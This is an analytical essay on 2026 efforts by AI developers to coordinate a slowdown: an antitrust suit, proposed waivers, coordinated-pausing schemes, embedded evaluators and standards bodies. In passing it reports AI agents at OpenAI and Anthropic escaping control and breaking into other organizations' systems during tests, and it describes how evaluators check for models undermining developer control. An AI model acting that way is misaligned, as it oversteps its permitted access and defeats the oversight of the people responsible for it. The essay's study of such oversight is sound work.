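The first case against the developers came within a week of their public calls to slow down. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers will get less for their money.

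According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite the statement that employees of the labs signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

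The plaintiffs' main difficulty will probably be proving an agreement. Executives who say on the same day that slower would be better haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and US law requires more than similar behavior. Each company also has its own reasons to slow down, as OpenAI did after its agents escaped. But an illegal agreement doesn't have to be signed, and a court can infer one from an invitation and matching replies. Private talks would help the plaintiffs more than public essays would. Business Today reports that the companies have been discussing an industry standards body, but talks about standards are not evidence of a pact to slow down.

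Damages would be hard to calculate too, since someone would have to estimate how good the missing models would have been. The plaintiffs also argue that competition produces responsible companies. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point in September, saying that customers won't buy a dangerous product. This is plausible when the harm falls on the customer, but much less so for a disaster that harms everyone else.

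The early disputes in the case have been procedural. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to let the company split off from what was still a proposed class action. The ruling did not address whether the companies broke the law.

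Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that nonprofits asked a California state court on November 12 to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies, including the four in the antitrust case. If a judge ordered such a freeze, the companies would be pausing under a court order instead of an agreement with each other, which would largely remove the antitrust problem.

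### Do the developers need a waiver?

Amodei foresaw this problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public policy work, also said the companies could work together on safety without a waiver.

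The two companies may be talking about different things. Lehane was referring to joint safety work, which the rule of reason probably allows. Amodei's proposal goes further, and Holland & Knight note that it could include limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Good legal advice would not be enough to make an agreement among rivals on such limits lawful.

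It's also unclear what an executive waiver could do. The Justice Department can state in a *business review letter* whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give similar advice. Neither stops customers from suing, so a letter would not have blocked the September suit. The developers would need a statute to block such suits.

Few antitrust specialists seem to want an exemption. Most of the experts in the Chamber's survey opposed one, and many wanted guidance. The survey is only a rough guide to opinion because it quotes its experts without naming them or giving numbers. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against competition.

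David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request a pretext for building a cartel. Others told Clubic that any exemption would favor established companies over newcomers. The strength of this charge depends on whom the agreement binds. If only the signatories slow down, newcomers get time to catch up, so the pause hardly protects the signatories from competition. But if the exemption also lets them set tests that every new model has to pass, or pay newcomers to stay small, they can use it to keep competitors out. A waiver could allow a temporary pause but neither of these practices. But Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, so the developers can't count on getting even a narrow waiver.

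### What is left for a private design

Competition law threatens balanced payments more than the other three properties the developers want, because the money has to come from rivals, and a court would find that feature the most suspicious. In the running example, the best self-financed rule earns the two developers 0.19 billion dollars more on average than a vote without payments, and it leads to a pause 28 percent of the time. This advantage disappears if the payments raise the pair's expected penalties by more than about 0.67 billion dollars per pause. Proof of progress makes payments more valuable, but an extra 1 billion dollars in expected penalties per pause would still cancel the benefit.

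Efficient pausing is the next property at risk, because a joint decision to stop may itself be an illegal restraint of competition. The legal risk also makes developers less willing to participate. Suppose each developer expects fines, damages and legal fees to cost it 1 billion per pause. Its gain from pausing falls from 6 billion to 5 billion, and the average joint gain from efficient pausing falls from 2 billion to about 1.2 billion. A developer that stays out bears none of this cost. A developer that regrets joining can report the others, as Daimler did, and the first to confess in the United States can usually avoid criminal charges.

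Competition law hinders honest reporting least, as long as the reports go to an evaluator and not to competitors. Holland & Knight observe that a company can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with anyone. If each developer does this on its own and lets the evaluators publish their findings, every company can see what evaluators found at the others and set its own pace. US law generally allows rivals to adapt to each other's behavior if they have no agreement to do so, so the kind of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe could arise legally.

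Announcing in advance that one will match a rival's restraint is riskier. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had told investors that it would stop undercutting its main rival if the rival did the same. The company settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's claim. Still, Hassabis's answer at Davos took the same conditional form, and a formal system of conditional pledges would put such offers in writing.

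A government could remove most of these obstacles by running the mechanism itself. If a law set the rule for pausing, and an agency collected the reports and handled the payments, the companies would be following the law rather than a private agreement. They are also free to lobby together for such a law. But informal encouragement from officials isn't enough. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known and approved of their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity.

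Congress has let businesses restrict competition under government supervision before. Since 1937 it has let fruit and vegetable growers limit what they sell under orders from the Department of Agriculture. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that serve national defense, if the government sponsors them and the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would work. It's doubtful that a pause would qualify, since the act exists mainly to increase production. An American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would need its approval too, or at least a good argument that European consumers benefit.

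## What have developers agreed so far, and what is missing?

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that AI developers pause together whenever a model fails a safety test, so that they don't have to negotiate each pause. Each frontier model undergoes tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the developer whose model failed contains it, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

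The scheme comes in four versions, ranging from public pressure to a legal duty.

| Version | Who reports a failed test | Who verifies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody officially, though whistleblowers may come forward | Each developer bears the cost of its own pause |
| Pausing agreement | The developer, to the other signatories | A third party runs the tests; developers monitor each other's pauses | The same, plus a contractual penalty for a breach |
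| Mutual auditor | One auditor that works for all signatories | The same auditor | Each developer bears its own cost, and they hire the auditor |
| Legal duty | The developer tells a regulator, which alerts the others | An outside auditor runs the tests; the regulator oversees the pause | The same, plus fines to the state for a breach |

No version of the scheme compensates a developer that loses more than the others, and no developer has to report its cost of pausing, so developers can't gain by exaggerating it. But the scheme also ignores those costs. In the running example, two developers with costs of 10 and 11 billion dollars would pause after a failed test and lose 9 billion dollars between them. The pause is worthwhile only if it benefits people outside the companies by at least that much.

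Developers may instead be tempted to manipulate the tests. A company that runs its own tests can run them in a way that keeps its models below the threshold, deliberately or not. If companies hire different auditors, a company that is behind may want to trigger a pause to catch up. A contractual penalty doesn't guarantee compliance either, because a developer can pay it and keep training. In the running example, if one breach ends the pause, a penalty of 2 billion deters a developer only if that developer's cost is at most 8 billion.

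Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement with each other, and they find a mutual auditor particularly promising. The auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, and its contract with each one would allow it to warn the others if that developer failed a test.

### What the companies promised in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, had committed the company to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to race regardless. But if two developers with such a policy are equally advanced, neither pauses, even if both would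 prefer a joint pause. The employees who signed the letter in July were asking for tools to solve this problem.

The pauses this summer were unilateral. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for models it planned to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies had found that their agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests.

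On September 12 Amodei proposed three steps, which the Associated Press summarizes in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. First, frontier companies would give independent evaluators offices, badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access". The companies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought the easiest of these agreements would be a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, and that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be among the hardest.

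Without waiting for anyone, Anthropic committed to the first step, which each company could take alone, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei argued that a joint slowdown has a limit, because democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. David Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should pace themselves voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know they wanted regulation that favored them.

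Three days after Amodei's essay, Meta's Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also put the responsibility on individual companies. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes him as telling companies not to release products whose safety they aren't confident in.

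Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord of September 29, which has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". None of these measures limits how fast a company can train its models.

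### Are the evaluators in place?

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The evaluators are to follow models through training, speak directly with employees and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic will keep training and releasing frontier models in the meantime, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* notes.

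Anthropic pays Accenture directly for safety evaluation, though it thinks pooled or government money should eventually fund such work. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. That gives Accenture other income to protect, even if its evaluation fee doesn't depend on what it finds.

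OpenAI took two months longer. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company named four organizations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
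- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these pilots in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December, and covers a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report. Transluce says that this is not employee-like access. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

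In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole program, objecting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the check an agreement to pause would most need.

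Outsiders could also learn of a breach from employees, who may now be more cautious about speaking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

Even with better access, an evaluator could easily miss a hidden training run. METR and a partner organization had six days on site at OpenAI to reconstruct a known incident, the July attack on the software company Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident.

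### A planned standards body and two declarations

OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported nine days later that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body appears not to have launched by early December.

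*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that its model is FINRA, the private organization that supervises American brokers. But FINRA has power because US law obliges most brokers to join and a federal agency oversees the organization, so expulsion can end a broker's business. A voluntary body could expel an AI developer, but the developer could keep training.

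李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The founders hadn't decided whether it would run tests itself. They didn't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although a model that crossed a capability threshold could bring its developer in later. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but that proposal stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

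In November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies joined several governments in signing a declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. Google and Meta had not signed. The declaration also includes plans for a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make developers easier to compare. It is not binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*.

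On December 4, King Charles III hosted the launch of the ten Dumfries House Principles, which call for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design (WSOC-TV, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The principles were not designed to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

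### The commitments compared

The table sets out what developers did or promised in 2026, along with the planned standards body.

| Commitment | Trigger | Depends on rivals? | Private information used | How outsiders check it | Cost of a breach | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February | Inadequate safeguards | Yes: no pause without a significant lead | Its own test results and estimate of its lead | Mainly through Anthropic's own reports | Reputation | None |
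| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, August and September | Incidents with their own agents | No | Internal incident reports | No known outside check of the pauses | Reputation | None |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Its own decision | No | Its plans for the next model | No known outside check | Reputation | None |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | None; continuous | No | Training, unreleased models, internal decisions | Accenture, perhaps METR | Reputation | Anthropic pays Accenture |
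| Assessors at OpenAI | None; fixed periods | No | Selected models, training data and test results | Four organizations, within agreed limits | Reputation; Transluce can disclose refusals | OpenAI covers Transluce's computing |
| White House accord | None | No | Internal safety controls | An outside auditor | No legal penalty | None between developers |
| Paris call | A serious incident, for warnings and shutdowns | No | Capabilities, risks, incidents | Some independent testing | None specified | None between developers |
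| Dumfries House Principles | None | No | None specified | None specified | None specified | None |
| Planned standards body | A capability threshold | Undecided | Test results, incident reports | Accredited auditors | Undecided | Undecided |

No developer promises in these commitments to slow down if its rivals do. Only Anthropic's policy depends on other companies, and under that policy a close rival is a reason to keep going. No developer reports what pausing would cost it. Developers don't pay each other, and the money that is paid goes to evaluation.

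The companies have made more progress on verification. Outside evaluators are starting to get access to unreleased models, which a mutual auditor would also need. But the terms Transluce published don't allow it to warn other developers about a dangerous result, and no company has agreed to pause training if an evaluator finds a problem at a rival.

### What a company reveals by pausing alone

The unilateral pauses suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic need no payment to stop some of their work for a few weeks. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so it should be at least as willing to join them in a pause of the same length and scope.

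The cost of a longer pause is much harder to infer. Suppose a developer stops for six weeks and its rivals know that it gained 1 billion dollars by stopping. They can then infer that the six weeks cost it at most 1 billion. If the cost rises in proportion to the length of the pause, 26 weeks would cost it at most 4.3 billion. If the cost rises with the square of the length, perhaps because customers leave a company that falls far behind, the limit is 18.8 billion. Costs in the running example lie between 0 and 12 billion, so the higher limit would rule out none of them.

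Rivals don't know what a company gains from pausing either. OpenAI paused after its agents escaped, when carrying on was unusually risky. California's attorney general later sued the company over what he called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. After an accident, a company may pause to limit its liability even if it would find the same pause too expensive in an ordinary month. Each company also chose what to stop and when, and presumably stopped the work it could most easily spare.

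A developer that keeps training may be waiting for a better deal, even if pausing would cost it little. If it pauses without compensation, its rivals have less reason to believe that it needs billions to pause again. Negotiations over compensation could therefore discourage the unilateral pauses that developers now make for free.

### First steps or cheap promises?

On a hopeful reading, the companies are building a deal in a sensible order. They can't enforce a pause until someone can see what each of them is training, so they have begun by giving evaluators access. METR examined OpenAI's July incident and, in October, was investigating Anthropic's. Accenture plans to work for other developers too. Either evaluator could become something close to a mutual auditor if the companies changed its contracts. The planned standards body could supply common thresholds and rules for reporting incidents.

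Sceptics can answer that promises reveal little when they are easy to make, and the list of signatories supports this view. Companies that want a slower pace signed the White House accord, but so did Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders argued against a joint slowdown. Nvidia also signed the Dumfries House Principles. If both sides will sign the same document, a signature doesn't show which developers would pause. Developers also dropped or weakened some promises when they became hard to keep. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge in February, and OpenAI's "employee-like access" became a set of limited pilots.

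The sceptical reading fits the accord and the declarations well, but it is less convincing about the evaluators. A company that lets outsiders examine an unreleased model risks an embarrassing report, and the risk is greater if it has more to hide. Admitting evaluators therefore reveals more about a company than signing a declaration does, though OpenAI's control over access and redactions weakens this signal. The evaluators mainly look for dangerous or deceptive behavior, so their findings would be useful for triggering a pause when a model fails a test. They would be less useful for deciding how much one developer should pay another.

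The assessments planned for 2027 should help settle the disagreement. If OpenAI widens access after an unfavorable report, the hopeful reading becomes more plausible. It would be a stronger sign if two developers let a shared evaluator warn each of them about the other's failed tests, and committed in advance to what they would stop doing after a warning.
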